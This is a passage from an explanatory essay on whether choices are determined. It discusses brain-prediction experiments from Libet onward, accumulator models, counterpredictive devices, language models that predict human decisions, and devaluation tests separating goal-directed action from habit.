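The thesis *Does Chance Hide Necessity?* (2014) concludes that Bell's theorem leaves determinism possible, and that choosing between determinism and indeterminism is at best a philosophical matter. It favours determinism because so many processes that look like chance, such as pseudorandom numbers, turn out to follow deterministic laws, and it argues that the rest may too. But the same reasoning can support indeterminism, because chance can produce what looks like a strict law. In a million tosses of a fair coin, the share of heads will almost certainly be within half a percentage point of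 50%.

Deterministic and indeterministic models can fit the same evidence. *Determinism and Indeterminism as Model Artefacts* (2025) compares choosing between them to the freedom physicists have to describe one situation in different mathematical terms. The paper still allows that reality may be fundamentally deterministic or indeterministic, and that new evidence may narrow the choice.

### If the woman's turns were undetermined

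The neighbour's record of the woman's left and right turns therefore can't show whether they were determined. Whatever odds best describe her turns, some deterministic model gives the same odds, though it may be one that Werndl would call a cheat. Even a rule that fitted every turn so far wouldn't exclude a little chance. The openness that List finds at the level of agents doesn't settle the question either, since it is compatible with both determinism and chance at the level of physics.

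Even if physicists one day found strong reasons to reject every deterministic version of quantum mechanics, they would still have to show that an undetermined event in the woman's brain made the difference between left and right.

Suppose they succeeded, because surgeons had secretly given her a chip that sends her left at the church if a certain atom has decayed overnight and right if it hasn't. Her turns would then be undetermined, but she would have less control over them than an ordinary commuter has. If the surgeons replaced the atom with a pseudorandom generator, her turns would become determined, and neither she nor the neighbour would notice any change. A libertarian can fairly say that an undetermined choice has to come from the woman herself, not from a chip, but proving that her turns were undetermined would not show that they came from her. Van Inwagen's replays of Alice raise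 the same doubt about a brain with no chip. The neighbour would learn more by seeing whether the chip still sent her towards the bridge on a day when the bridge was shut.

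## What successful prediction shows

A record of someone's behaviour can't show whether her choices were determined, but brain activity might show that they were settled before she was aware of making them. Several experimenters have looked for activity that predicts decisions this early. How much a successful prediction shows depends partly on its accuracy, but more on how it was made.

### Libet's clock

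In *Time of Conscious Intention to Act*, Libet, Gleason and colleagues (1983) asked students to watch a spot of light circle a clock face every 2.56 seconds. After the first full turn, each student flexed the fingers or wrist of the right hand whenever the urge came, then reported where the spot had been when they first felt it. Scalp electrodes recorded the readiness potential, a slow change in voltage that usually begins before a voluntary movement.

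The voltage began to change before the reported urge, by an average of about 350 milliseconds when the students said that all their movements had been spontaneous and about 800 milliseconds when they had planned some of them. *Volition and the Brain*, which looks back at the experiment, puts the urge only about 200 milliseconds before the movement. Libet and colleagues concluded that the brain can begin a voluntary act before the person is aware of having decided.

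These results come from only five students and depend on how accurately they could time an urge. As a check, the experimenters gave the students faint pulses on the hand at random moments and asked when they felt each one, but people may make different errors in timing an urge than in timing a pulse. *Manipulations of Libet clock parameters affect intention timing awareness* reports experiments that varied the clock's speed, markings and size, and found that such changes can shift the time people give.

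A bigger limitation is that Libet and colleagues didn't predict any movements. Each readiness potential was an average of 40 recordings that all ended in a movement, so the averages can't show how often the same voltage change occurs without one. The students did report occasional urges they didn't act on.

### Sixty per cent, several seconds ahead

In *Unconscious determinants of free decisions in the human brain* (2008), Soon, Brass and colleagues had participants lie in a brain scanner and press a left or right button, whichever they chose, when they felt the urge. A new letter appeared on a screen every half second, and participants later reported which letter had been showing when they decided. They waited about 22 seconds on average before pressing, and nearly nine times out of ten they reported deciding within a second of the press.

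A computer program then learned to recognise the patterns of brain activity that went with each button. In a region at the very front of the brain, these patterns predicted the choice seven seconds before the person made it. The scanner measures changes in blood flow, which lag behind neural activity, so Soon and colleagues estimated that the activity itself came up to ten seconds before the choice. The predictions were right about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. *Tracking the Unconscious Generation of Free Decisions Using Ultra-High Field fMRI* describes a similar experiment with a stronger scanner, in which 57 per cent of predictions were right. Koenig-Robert and Pearson (2019), in *Decoding the contents and strength of imagery before volitional engagement*, predicted, up to 11 seconds before people decided, which of two pictures they would choose to imagine.

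Information theory can measure how much a prediction like this reveals. One bit is the information needed to settle a choice between two equally likely options. If a prediction is right with probability *p*, whichever option the person chooses, it supplies 1 + *p* log<sub>2</sub> *p* + (1 − *p*) log<sub>2</sub> (1 − *p*) bits. For *p* = 0.6, this is 1 − 0.442 − 0.529, or about 0.03 of a bit, so about 97 per cent of the uncertainty remains.

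| Accuracy on an even two-way choice | Information per prediction |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0 bits |
| 57% | 0.01 |
| 60% | 0.03 |
| 80% | 0.28 |
| 91% | 0.56 |
| 99% | 0.92 |

Early brain activity may settle a choice even if scans predict that choice only 60 per cent of the time, because the scanner can't pick out single neurons and may misread the activity. Or the early activity may only shift the odds to 60:40, with something later making the difference. The accuracy figure would be the same in both cases. In Scientific American's *Neuroscientists Should Set a High Bar for Evidence against Free Will*, Aaron Schurger, Adina Roskies and Uri Maoz warn that 60 per cent may reflect only a tendency towards one option. They add that some ways of filtering brain recordings leak information from later moments into earlier ones, which can make a prediction seem to come sooner than it did.

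A person's last choice predicts the next about as well as brain scans do. *Predictive brain signals best predict upcoming and not previous choices* (Soon, Allefeld and colleagues, 2014) found that the previous button press alone predicted the next with 62 to 64 per cent accuracy. Critics had suggested that the scanner was only detecting traces of the previous choice. But the same brain activity didn't reveal which button the person had pressed last time, so the early activity does seem to concern the coming choice. Still, few people would give up their belief in free will because one button press slightly helps to predict the next, and the scans help about as much.

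### Recording single neurons

Fried, Mukamel and Kreiman (2011), in *Internally Generated Preactivation of Single Neurons in Human Medial Frontal Cortex*, measured brain activity much more directly, by recording individual neurons in 12 people with epilepsy. Doctors had placed electrodes in the patients' brains to find where their seizures began. The patients did a version of Libet's task. Of 760 neurons recorded in the middle of the frontal lobe, 128 changed their firing rate in the 400 milliseconds before the reported urge. Using the activity of 256 neurons from an area involved in preparing movements, a program could predict the coming decision with more than 80 per cent accuracy 700 milliseconds before the patients were aware of it.

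This figure isn't directly comparable with Soon's 60 per cent. Soon and colleagues predicted which button someone would press. Fried and colleagues used a program to detect when a decision was near, by distinguishing activity shortly before an urge from activity earlier in the same trial. The patients had agreed to press the key at some point, so predicting that they would do so didn't require a brain recording. The result does show that relevant brain activity precedes the urge, as expected if decisions develop from earlier brain activity.

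### How averaging can create an early decision

These experimenters started from a movement or an urge and looked at what came before it. Schurger, Sitt and Dehaene (2012), in *An Accumulator Model for Spontaneous Neural Activity Prior to Self-Initiated Movement*, showed how working backwards like this can produce what looks like an early decision. Their model has four steps:

1. The instruction to move at some point gives a weak, steady push towards moving. It raises activity in the brain, but not far enough to cause a movement.
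2. Random fluctuations push the activity up and down, and the effect of each one slowly fades.
3. When the activity happens to reach a threshold, the person moves.
4. The experimenter lines up many recordings at the moment of movement and averages them backwards from there.

The average rises steadily towards the movement because every recording in it ended at the threshold. Suppose someone found all the days on which a share price first reached £100 and averaged the price over the hour before. If the price had only been wandering at random, the average would still climb to £100, and no news would have started the climb.

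In the model, the activity *x* changes over a short time *dt* by (*I* − *kx*)*dt* plus a random amount, where *I* is the steady push and *k* is the rate at which activity leaks away. Gavenas, Schurger and Maoz (2025), in *Probing for intentions*, set *I* at 0.11, *k* at 0.5 and the threshold for movement at 0.298. Without the random part, the activity would settle at 0.11 ÷ 0.5 = 0.22, where the push and the leak balance, and the person would never move. A random fluctuation has to carry it the rest of the way to the threshold. With these values, a fluctuation takes about 1.4 seconds to lose half its size, so the averaged curve begins to rise a second or more before the movement, even though nothing special happened when the rise began.

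Schurger and colleagues also derived a new prediction from the model. If people have to respond to an interruption at a random moment, they should respond faster when their brain activity already happens to be near the threshold. A slow change in voltage should therefore precede the fastest responses, even though nobody was preparing to move at that moment. A second experiment confirmed the prediction.

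*Moderate manipulation to somatosensory feedback does not affect Libet-style intentional action* (Shum, Galang and Brass, 2025) describes a version of the model with two thresholds, which can also explain the urges that Libet's students didn't act on. In this version, a person feels an intention when the activity crosses the first threshold and moves if it reaches the second. If the activity falls back before reaching the second, she feels the urge but doesn't move.

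The model is not evidence for indeterminism. The fluctuations are random only in the sense that they are unrelated to a reason for moving, and they may well have causes. Shum and colleagues cite research in which people doing Libet's task were more likely to press the key while breathing out.

Noise may not be the whole explanation. *Precursor processes of human self-initiated action* (Khalighinejad, Schurger and colleagues, 2018) found that brain signals became less variable before people acted on their own initiative, which suggests that some consistent preparation also takes place. A rival model, in which activity rises in a straight line at a different speed on each trial, can also reproduce the shape of the readiness potential. Even so, researchers can no longer safely assume that the start of the averaged curve marks the moment of an unconscious decision.

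### Choices with something at stake

Participants in Libet's experiment had no reason to move at one moment rather than another. *Neural precursors of decisions that matter* (Maoz, Yaffe and colleagues, 2019) compared arbitrary choices like these with choices that had consequences. It showed 18 people pairs of non-profit organisations. In some blocks of trials, participants chose which organisation should receive $1,000. In others, both organisations received $500 whichever key the participants pressed. A readiness potential appeared before the arbitrary choices but not before the consequential ones. We would expect this from the accumulator model, because the merits of the two organisations should drive a considered choice, leaving noise with less influence.

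The evidence that the readiness potential was smaller before considered choices is stronger than the evidence that it was absent. The first statistical test for its absence was inconclusive, and a second, which measured the voltage against a different baseline, gave only moderate support. Even if it was absent, some other unconscious activity might have preceded the choices. The result also has no bearing on whether the considered choices were determined.

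Gavenas and colleagues tested whether the early build-up is related to feeling ready to move. Twenty-four students pressed a space bar whenever they liked after about three seconds. On about 39 per cent of trials a tone sounded before they pressed, and they had to try not to press and say whether they had been preparing to. The build-up before the tone was about the same whether they answered yes or no, but it was clearly larger when the tone came too late for them to stop. When the researchers counted those late trials as "yes" answers, the build-up seemed to differ between "yes" and "no", which may explain why some earlier experiments found a difference.

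So the early build-up is probably not a conscious intention, but it could still be an unconscious one. To examine this, Gavenas and colleagues simulated several models. The only one that matched their results combined the noisy accumulator with the assumption that people answer by judging whether activity rises or falls just after the tone. If that is right, the students were partly reporting what happened after the interruption. But the researchers also found that if people base their answers on some unrelated brain signal, none of the models predicts a difference before the tone, so the results would no longer favour the noisy accumulator. A rhythm over the motor cortex may be such a signal, because it was weaker before the tone when students said they had been preparing.

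*Tracing the neural trajectories of evidence accumulation and motor preparation processes* (Fong, Garrett and colleagues, 2026) compared free choices with forced ones. The 49 adult participants saw either a two-coloured balloon and chose one of its colours, or a one-coloured balloon and had to accept that colour. They pressed the same key as soon as they had decided and indicated the colour afterwards. In both cases, a signal towards the back of the head climbed before the key press, and it climbed faster when the decision was quicker. Free choices took longer, 1.10 seconds on average compared with 0.86, but the signal reached about the same level just before the press, with no reliable difference between free and forced choices.

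Free and forced choices could form in the same way but draw on different evidence, so the similarity between them doesn't show that the free choices were secretly forced. In *Are Your Choices Really Yours?* (2026), Fong and Feuerriegel argue that in a free choice the brain weighs evidence drawn from the person's own preferences, goals and experiences. This is plausible, but the signals in their experiment track how a decision forms, not what evidence goes into it, and the researchers didn't use them to predict which colour anyone would pick. Most people also care little about balloon colours. Even the forced trials required a small decision, because participants had to identify the colour before pressing the key.

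These results are compatible with those of Maoz and colleagues, who studied a different signal and compared important choices with unimportant ones. When Fong and colleagues looked at a version of the readiness potential over the left side of the brain, they found no clear sign that it tracked the weighing of evidence.

### Predictions that go through a person's reasons

In the experiment by Maoz and colleagues, the choices that mattered were also much easier to predict than the arbitrary ones. The participants had rated the organisations beforehand in a questionnaire. When $1,000 was at stake, their choices agreed with their ratings 91 per cent of the time, rising to 99 per cent when the ratings were far apart. For arbitrary choices, the figure was only 52 per cent. If we treat the ratings as predictions, 91 per cent accuracy gives nearly 20 times as much information as Soon's scans.

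As with List's drink orders, that kind of success is compatible with choice as control, because it depends on people's own values. The case is different if the woman has the surgeons' chip, which depends on whether an atom decays. Once the atom has or hasn't decayed, the surgeons can predict her turn without knowing what she wants or believes.

A prediction from a brain recording may still be based on a person's reasons, because her reasons must have some basis in her brain and the recording may be picking that up. Predictions from ordinary facts about people aren't always based on their reasons. A supermarket might use someone's postcode to predict what she will buy without knowing why she wants it.

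An observer can tell which kind of prediction he has by changing the person's reasons after he has made it. He might scan the woman's brain at 7.40 each morning and, whenever the bridge is open, correctly predict that she will turn right towards it. To test this kind of prediction, he makes it as usual, then tosses a coin. If it lands heads, he shuts the bridge and tells her before she reaches the church. If she responds to reasons, his prediction should fail on about half the mornings, because nothing in her brain at 7.40 could have shown how the coin would land. If it never fails, she is turning right even when she knows the bridge is shut. A perfect record in this test would count heavily against her having control, whereas the same record on ordinary mornings would not.

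Matthias Schultze-Kraft, John-Dylan Haynes and colleagues did something similar on a much shorter timescale in *The point of no return in vetoing self-initiated movements* (2016). A computer monitored people's brain activity for the readiness potential while they waited to press a pedal, and it switched on a red light when it predicted a movement. A red light in a laboratory game is a trivial reason to stop, but people could still stop in response to it if it came on more than about 200 milliseconds before they would have moved. The readiness potential therefore doesn't commit anyone to moving for most of its duration.

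Soon and colleagues did not test their much earlier signal in this way. In a press release on idw, a German science news service, they said the study did not rule out free will, and that they still had to find out whether people could reverse a decision these brain areas had prepared.

### Whether perfect prediction would refute choice

A hypothetical machine scans the woman's brain each morning and seals its prediction in an envelope, which the neighbour opens in the evening. In ten years the machine has never been wrong, even on mornings when something unexpected happened on the way. It must therefore have had information about the street as well as about her brain.

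This record would be strong evidence that her turns did not depend on chance after the scan. Like any run of repeated trials, it could not be conclusive, but few libertarians would want to base their argument on the remaining doubt.

What a successful prediction would show about control depends on how the machine works, because two machines could put the same prediction in the envelope for different reasons. One might simulate her thinking, working out before she sets off that she will hear about a closure on the radio, want to be on time and therefore turn left. That machine succeeds because her reasoning governs where she goes. Another might read the surgeons' chip and succeed because her reasoning makes no difference.

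Even the first machine adds little to the incompatibilist argument against her freedom. An incompatibilist may reply that she wasn't free, because the machine could only work if the outcome was fixed before she thought about it. But if her choice was determined, whether it was free depends on whether a determined choice can be free, and the answer to that is the same whether or not anyone built a machine to predict hers.

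People may also dislike the idea of a perfect predictor because they fear being exploited, which is a separate concern from determinism. Someone who could always predict what the woman would do could exploit her, as the tentacled snake exploits fish. That would be a good reason to keep her brain scans private, but she may still be choosing even if others can exploit her.

### Doing the opposite

The machine's predictions stay in sealed envelopes because if the woman read that she would turn right, she could turn left to prove the prediction wrong. Many people feel that this power to defy a prediction separates a person from a mechanism.

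The philosopher Michael Scriven argued in *An Essential Unpredictability in Human Behavior* (1965) that a prediction might fail even if it is kept secret. If the woman wants above all to defy the machine, and has the same data about herself and an equally good computer, she can work out what is in the envelope and do the opposite. David Lewis and Jane Richardson replied in *Scriven on Human Unpredictability* (1966) that Scriven had assumed both sides could finish their calculations. The machine has to work through her calculation to predict her, and she has to work through the machine's to defy it, so if one has enough time to finish, the other may not.

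When the prediction is public, there is no such race, and a person can easily defy it. Even a simple machine could make it fail. Someone could wire a box with a microphone, a red lamp and a green lamp so that the word "red" turns on the green lamp and the word "green" turns on the red one. Anyone who tells the box which lamp will light will be wrong, although every part of the box follows a fixed rule.

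The philosopher Jenann Ismael examines this puzzle in *Determinism, Counterpredictive Devices, and the Impossibility of Laplacean Intelligences* (2019). In 1814, Pierre-Simon Laplace had imagined an intelligence that knew the complete state of a deterministic universe and could calculate its whole future. Ismael asks what would happen if this intelligence had to reveal its prediction to a device like the box. It seems that the prediction must be correct and that the device must make it false.

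The contradiction disappears once we count the announcement as one of the causes of what the box does. Determinism implies that the earlier state of the world fixes both the announcement and the lamp, but not that anyone can correctly announce the lamp's colour to a box wired to make every announcement false. A bystander who hears "red" and keeps quiet can predict the green lamp every time.

So if the woman defies a prediction, this is no evidence that her choice was undetermined. It shows that what she hears can affect what she does, but the same is true of the box, which has no goals. Nor does going along with a prediction show that she had no choice. If the neighbour tells her that she will go round by the station on Monday, she will probably agree and do it, because the bridge is shut and she has little interest in proving him wrong.

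Some predictions can come true even after everyone has heard them and reacted. Suppose a candidate would win 60 per cent of the vote if the published forecast gave her 0 per cent, and loses a fifth of a point for each point in the forecast because her supporters become complacent. A forecast of 50 per cent will then be correct, since 60 − 10 = 50. The economist Herbert Simon showed in 1954 that an accurate public forecast of this kind exists whenever the vote responds to the forecast without sudden jumps. No such forecast exists for the box, because it has only two responses and always switches to the one that wasn't forecast.

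### Language models that predict people

Researchers can now predict many human decisions without brain recordings. In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (2025), Marcel Binz and colleagues took Llama, an open language model from Meta, and trained it further on written records of 160 psychology experiments, in which more than 60,000 people had made over 10 million choices. The resulting model, Centaur, takes a description of an experiment and a person's choices so far, and gives a probability for each thing the person might do next.

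Binz and colleagues tested Centaur on participants left out of its training data. Centaur predicted these participants' choices better than specialised psychological models in all but one of the experiments compared. Its average score was equivalent to assigning a probability of about 64 per cent to what the person did, compared with about 57 per cent for the specialised models. This is a clear improvement, but it leaves much of the participants' behaviour unpredicted.

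Critics dispute whether Centaur captures how people think. Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues pointed out that it could recall 256 digits in a test of short-term memory, where people usually manage about seven. Other researchers objected that predicting one choice at a time is easier than imitating a person, because the model is always given the person's actual choices up to that point. In *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (2025), Sabrina Namazova and colleagues had Centaur generate whole sessions by itself, and its behaviour differed systematically from that of human participants.

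The most relevant criticism of Centaur is that at least some of its success seems to come from patterns in the sequence of choices, such as a tendency to repeat or alternate, rather than from what people were trying to do. In *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?* (2025), Wei Liu and Nai Ding removed the instructions that told participants what the task was, or replaced them with an order to give the same answer every time. Centaur's predictions got worse, but in several cases they were still better than those of the specialised models, even though a person given that order would have followed it.

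Joon Sung Park and colleagues came closer to predicting people from their reasons in *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (2024). They interviewed 1,052 Americans for about two hours each about their lives and opinions. They gave each transcript to a language model and had it answer a long social survey as that person would. The model matched about 69 per cent of the participants' answers. When the participants took the survey again two weeks later, they matched about 81 per cent of their own earlier answers, so the model did about 85 per cent as well as they did.

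A survey answer has no consequences for the person giving it, so these results may not carry over to decisions that do. They also don't show whether the remaining errors come from chance or from facts that the interviews missed. A model could match someone's answers because it captures her reasons, or because people who talk like her tend to give similar answers. To tell these apart, researchers could give people new information that changes what they have reason to do, and see whether the model's predictions change when their behaviour does.

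## What a change of habit shows

Since the early 1980s, psychologists have tried to tell goal-directed actions from habits, which can look identical, by changing what an animal has reason to do and seeing whether its behaviour changes. A goal-directed action depends on how much the animal now wants the outcome and whether it has learned that the action produces it. A stimulus triggers a habit however much the animal now wants the outcome. A rat that presses a lever for food could be doing either, and so could the woman when she turns right at the church.

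The standard way to tell them apart is outcome devaluation, which has three steps:

1. Train a hungry rat to press a lever for food pellets.
2. Make the pellets unwanted, for example by letting the rat eat some and then injecting it with lithium chloride, which makes it feel sick.
3. Put the rat back with the lever, deliver no pellets, and count how often it presses.

The rat should now press less if the pressing was goal-directed, and carry on pressing if it was a habit. The experiment is a laboratory version of Fischer and Ravizza's test for reasons-responsiveness in which only one reason changes.

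### Why the test gives no food

If the lever still produced pellets in the third step, even a rat with a pure habit would soon stop pressing. Suppose the rat stores one number for how good pressing has been, and after each press the number moves a tenth of the way towards the value of whatever followed. The number starts at 1, and a pellet that disgusts the rat is worth −1. After one press the number is 0.8, and after seven it is below zero. The rat would then stop without using any knowledge that pressing produces pellets.

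When pressing stops producing food, a rat presses less and less, at the same rate whether or not it still likes the pellets. So if a rat that has turned against the pellets presses less from the start, it must be combining two things it learned separately, that pressing produces pellets and that the pellets are nasty.

Imagine three rats, A, B and C, that press a lever equally often before the test. The experimenter makes the pellets unwanted for A and B but not for C.

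| Rat | Presses per minute in training | Presses per minute in the test |
|---|---|---|
| A, pellets made unwanted | 20 | 6 |
| B, pellets made unwanted | 20 | 17 |
| Comparison rat, pellets still wanted | 20 | 18 |

Rat A presses a third as often as the comparison rat, so its pressing was goal-directed. Rat B presses about as often as the comparison rat, so its pressing looks like a habit. No record of their pressing in training, however long, would have distinguished the two rats. Fabre had the same problem with his digger wasp, since he only ever moved her cricket.

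The conclusion about rat B holds only if the second step worked. If B still likes the pellets, it has as good a reason to press as the comparison rat. Experimenters therefore check that B now refuses the pellets.

### From action to habit

Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson reported the effect in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation* (1981). Their rats earned one kind of food by pressing a lever and received another kind free. The experimenters then made some rats ill after eating the earned food and others ill after eating the free food. In the test without food, the rats that had developed an aversion to the earned food pressed less than the others. Illness alone can't explain this, because both groups had been ill.

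Adams then varied the amount of training in *Variations in the Sensitivity of Instrumental Responding to Reinforcer Devaluation* (1982). Rats that had made 100 rewarded presses cut back when he devalued the pellets, but rats that had made 500 kept pressing about as much as rats that still wanted the pellets. The extra practice, which psychologists call overtraining, seemed to have turned an action into a habit.

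Dickinson later argued that overtrained rats form habits because they press at a steady, high rate and so no longer experience what happens when they press less. He did not think repetition itself was the cause, since a short period of training can also produce a habit if pressing more earns hardly any more food.

Whether extended practice turns an action into a habit depends on the schedule of rewards. Suppose a pellet becomes available every ten seconds on average and the next press collects it. A rat that presses 60 times a minute gets nearly six pellets a minute, and pressing twice as fast gets it hardly any more. On a ratio schedule, where, for example, every tenth press delivers a pellet, pressing twice as fast doubles the number of pellets. Garr, Padovan-Hernandez and colleagues (2021) overtrained rats on ratio schedules in *Maintained goal-directed control with overtraining on ratio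 schedules*. The rats' pressing stayed goal-directed, and even seemed to become more so with practice.

So the neighbour can't infer that the woman's walk is a habit just because she has taken it a thousand times. It would help to know whether she sometimes goes another way and notices the difference.

### Making the action pointless

Contingency degradation leaves the reward attractive but makes the action useless for getting it. Psychologists measure an action's usefulness as the probability of a reward with the action minus the probability without it. If a rat gets a reward 60 per cent of the time when it presses a lever and never when it does nothing, the difference is 0.6. If the experimenter then gives free rewards 60 per cent of the time when the rat does nothing, the difference falls to zero. A rat whose pressing is goal-directed should slow down, while a rat pressing out of habit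 should continue.

This test is harder to interpret than devaluation, because rewards keep arriving and the rat can learn from them. A free pellet that arrives while the rat is grooming may strengthen grooming. Experimenters can control for this by training rats on two actions that earn different foods and then giving one of the foods free. The rats mostly neglect the action that earns the free food, whereas they would neglect both if they had only learned to groom.

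### The trouble with overtraining people

In 2009 Elizabeth Tricomi and colleagues reported that people form habits the same way Adams's rats did. Their participants pressed keys to earn two snacks, then ate one of the snacks until they no longer wanted it. Those who had trained for one day pressed less for that snack afterwards, but those who had trained for three days did not.

De Wit, Kindt and colleagues (2018), in *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits*, tried to produce habits by overtraining in five experiments and failed each time. In one, students pressed foot pedals to avoid electric shocks to their wrists. When the experimenters disconnected the electrodes from one wrist, the students mostly stopped pressing for that side, whether they had practised each response twice or 33 times. Two other experiments repeated Tricomi's. In the New York version, people in the one-day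 group averaged 1,897 presses and people in the three-day group 8,642, compared with the 500 that Adams's rats had needed to form a habit, yet both groups pressed less for the snack they had just filled up on.

One possible explanation is that a few days is too short to form a habit. De Wit and colleagues cite a diary study in which people took 66 days on average. They also describe a field experiment that resembles a devaluation test after years of practice. People who said they had a strong habit of eating popcorn at the cinema ate more of it there than others did, even when it was stale, but they did not do so in a meeting room.

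Others suggested instead that people form habits too quickly for the experiments to detect. Eva Pool and colleagues, and later Rani Gera and colleagues, repeated Tricomi's experiment and again found no effect of extra training. But most participants in both groups had hardly changed their behaviour, so perhaps one day of training had been enough to make it habitual.

Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026), in *The evaluation of devaluation*, offered a simpler explanation, that many of these people still wanted the snack or expected to want it later. They replaced the snacks with pictures of gold and diamonds that were worth money, and after training they announced that one of the two would now cost money. Of the 107 students, 71 clearly changed their behaviour. The share was 56 per cent after one day's training and 77 per cent after three, so if anything practice made people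 more flexible. Those who kept pressing also tended to rate the devalued picture as less unpleasant than the others did.

This is good evidence against habits that form in a day, but failed devaluation may not fully explain the results. The size of the change or difference in ratings correlated with the size of the change in behaviour at 0.32 in the new experiment, and at 0.20 and 0.28 in the two earlier ones. These correlations account for about 4 to 10 per cent of the variation between people, though the ratings are a crude measure of what someone wants.

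Contingency degradation has done no better. *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans* (Molinero, Martínez-López and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments in which people practised pressing one key four times as much as another. Pressing either key then reduced the chance of a reward from 90 to 60 per cent. In the largest experiment, with 147 people, participants pressed each key in about 91 per cent of the available one-second periods before this change. Afterwards, the rate fell to 40 per cent for the overtrained key and 38 per cent for the other, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The people who kept pressing tended to believe, mistakenly, that it still worked, so many of them were probably still trying to get the reward.

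At least one study found a positive result. *A novel free-operant framework enables experimental habit induction in humans* describes a phone game that people played in their daily lives, and longer training did make them less sensitive to devaluation. Oddly, the keenest players, who had the most practice, were more likely to remain goal-directed.

Old responses also reappear when people have to hurry. In *Does time pressure reveal habits?*, Rafei, Suddell and colleagues (2026) trained people for six days to give one of two responses to each of four pictures. They then switched the correct responses for two of the pictures. With less than half a second to prepare, people were right 89 per cent of the time on the unchanged pictures but 64 per cent on the switched ones. Given more time, they made far fewer of the old responses.

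A second group had the same training but then took a devaluation test, in which they had to hold back a response instead of changing it. More time made little difference. Even in the shortest period, people held back on about 83 per cent of the trials where they should have. Some of their slips may have been memory failures, since by the last day they remembered less well which picture led to which outcome.

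By 2026, experimenters could show that people fall back on practised responses under time pressure, but they had no reliable way to reproduce Adams's result in people within a few days. For an observer, this makes passing the test more informative than failing it. A person who stops pressing when the reward turns bad, without having experienced the bad result of pressing, is using what she knows about the reward. If she keeps pressing instead, she may have a habit, but she may also still want the reward, have misunderstood the change or be bored.

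### A program that passes

Two short computer programs show what passing the test does and doesn't establish. The first stores two facts, that pressing produces a pellet and that a pellet is worth 10. Before each move it looks up both facts and presses if the value is above zero. If someone changes the value to −5, it stops pressing at once. The second stores only a number for how good pressing has been. Changing the pellet's value doesn't change that number, so the program keeps pressing.

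The first program passes the devaluation test and the second fails, yet both are deterministic. Passing is therefore evidence that goals control behaviour, but it doesn't show whether the behaviour was determined. Adding a random number generator to the second program would make its presses less regular but wouldn't help it pass.

Researchers call the first kind of program model-based, because it uses a model of what its actions lead to, and the second kind model-free. De Wit and colleagues cite experiments in which people who learned in a more model-based way also adjusted better to devaluation. The phone-game study found no such link. The labels can also be misleading. *Context-dependent interaction between goal-directed and habitual control under time pressure* (Wagner, Frölich and colleagues, 2026) represents goal-directed choice with a rule that only updates a stored value for each response.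 This causes no problem in the study's task, where the chances of reward never changed, but a rat using only this rule would fail a devaluation test.

A program could also pass without looking ahead. Training on thousands of simulated rats, levers and pellets could teach it the rule "if illness has followed the pellets, don't press". In the standard test, it would then behave just like the program that looks up what pressing produces. An experimenter could tell them apart only by devaluing the pellets in a way that never came up in training, perhaps by making them set off a painful noise. The program that looks ahead would stop pressing as soon as it had the new value, while the one with the rule would continue.

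### Can clever behaviour always be redescribed?

The psychologist Daniel Povinelli has raised a similar objection to claims that chimpanzees understand what others can see. In experiments that Brian Hare and colleagues published in 2000, a low-ranking chimpanzee tended to go for food that a dominant rival couldn't see. The chimpanzee might have been reasoning about what the rival could see, or it might have been following a rule about behaviour, such as "leave food alone if a dominant animal has been facing it". Povinelli and Jennifer Vonk argued that experiments of this kind can't distinguish between the two, because a chimpanzee would have to work out what is in another's mind from observed behaviour, and a rule could refer to that same behaviour directly.

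The rats' behaviour could also be explained by a simple rule, "press less after being ill". That rule predicts that rats made ill after eating the free food would press as little as rats made ill after eating the pellets they had earned, but Adams and Dickinson found that they pressed more. A critic could suggest instead that the sight of the lever reminds the rat of the nasty food and puts it off. In *Bidirectional Instrumental Conditioning* (1996), Dickinson and colleagues trained rats to push a pole one way for one food and the other way for another. When they devalued one food, the rats pushed less in the direction that had earned it. Both foods were earned with the same pole, so being put off by the pole can't explain the choice of direction.

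Nobody can refute the claim that some rule explains the behaviour, because a critic can always think of another rule. But each specific rule makes predictions, and in situations new to the animal these usually differ from the predictions of planning.

Povinelli accepted that a suitable experiment could make progress, and he and Vonk proposed one. A chimpanzee would try on two visors that looked different from outside and find that it could see through only one of them. The experimenters would then test whether it begged from the person wearing that visor. Because the chimpanzee would never have watched anyone wearing either visor, it would have no existing rule about how people behave in them. Katja Karg and colleagues tried a version of this in *The Goggles Experiment* (2015). Chimpanzees used their own experience of an object to work out what a human competitor could see through it, but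 not in a task that measured whether they followed a person's gaze.

A critic can still describe the successful chimpanzees as following a rule about objects they couldn't see through. But as such rules become general enough to cover new cases, they become more like the ability they were meant to replace. A rat that follows the rule "do whatever leads to what you now want most" is pursuing a goal. The first of the two programs follows the same rule, and being a program doesn't make it less goal-directed.

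### Breaking a routine on purpose

In a devaluation experiment, the experimenter changes what the outcome is worth. People sometimes change their routines without prompting. Suppose the woman decides on Sunday that she is in a rut, tells the neighbour that she will walk past the station all week, and does so. The bridge is open, and she still wants to get to work.

This is a useful test in the neighbour's case because her record of a thousand mornings suggests that she will turn right, but on Sunday she said she intended to turn left. If she turns left, her intention will have predicted her behaviour better than her record did, which is good evidence for what List calls causal control. It is not evidence that her decision was undetermined, because something may have caused her dissatisfaction, and a person who tires of every routine after three years may be quite predictable.

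Her success also shows that she can override the routine, which the man with the washing compulsion may be unable to do. Experiments on obsessive-compulsive disorder suggest that people differ in this ability. In one that De Wit and colleagues describe, patients were more likely than other people to keep pressing a pedal that had prevented a shock, even after the experimenters had disconnected the electrodes. They suspect that the patients had habits no stronger than anyone else's but were less able to override them.

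People can override even a routine they have barely noticed. Wagner and colleagues had 60 people respond to lights by pressing keys within 0.6 seconds. In half of the blocks, the lights repeated a sequence of 12 positions, which participants weren't told about. Occasionally two lights came on, and participants could choose between a key that was rewarded 80 per cent of the time and one that was rewarded 20 per cent of the time. They relied on the practised sequence when it led to the better key and suppressed it when it led to the worse one. They weren't trying to break a routine, but the result suggests that people can restrain a habit within a fraction of a second when it conflicts with a goal.

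Trying to change a habit doesn't always work, and diary studies have found that intentions only weakly predict behaviour that people have repeated many times. The neighbour should therefore watch the woman for the whole week, including any morning when she is late. If she turns left when she has time to think and right when she is rushing, her goals determine her route on some mornings and habit does on others.

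## Whether goals can be read from behaviour

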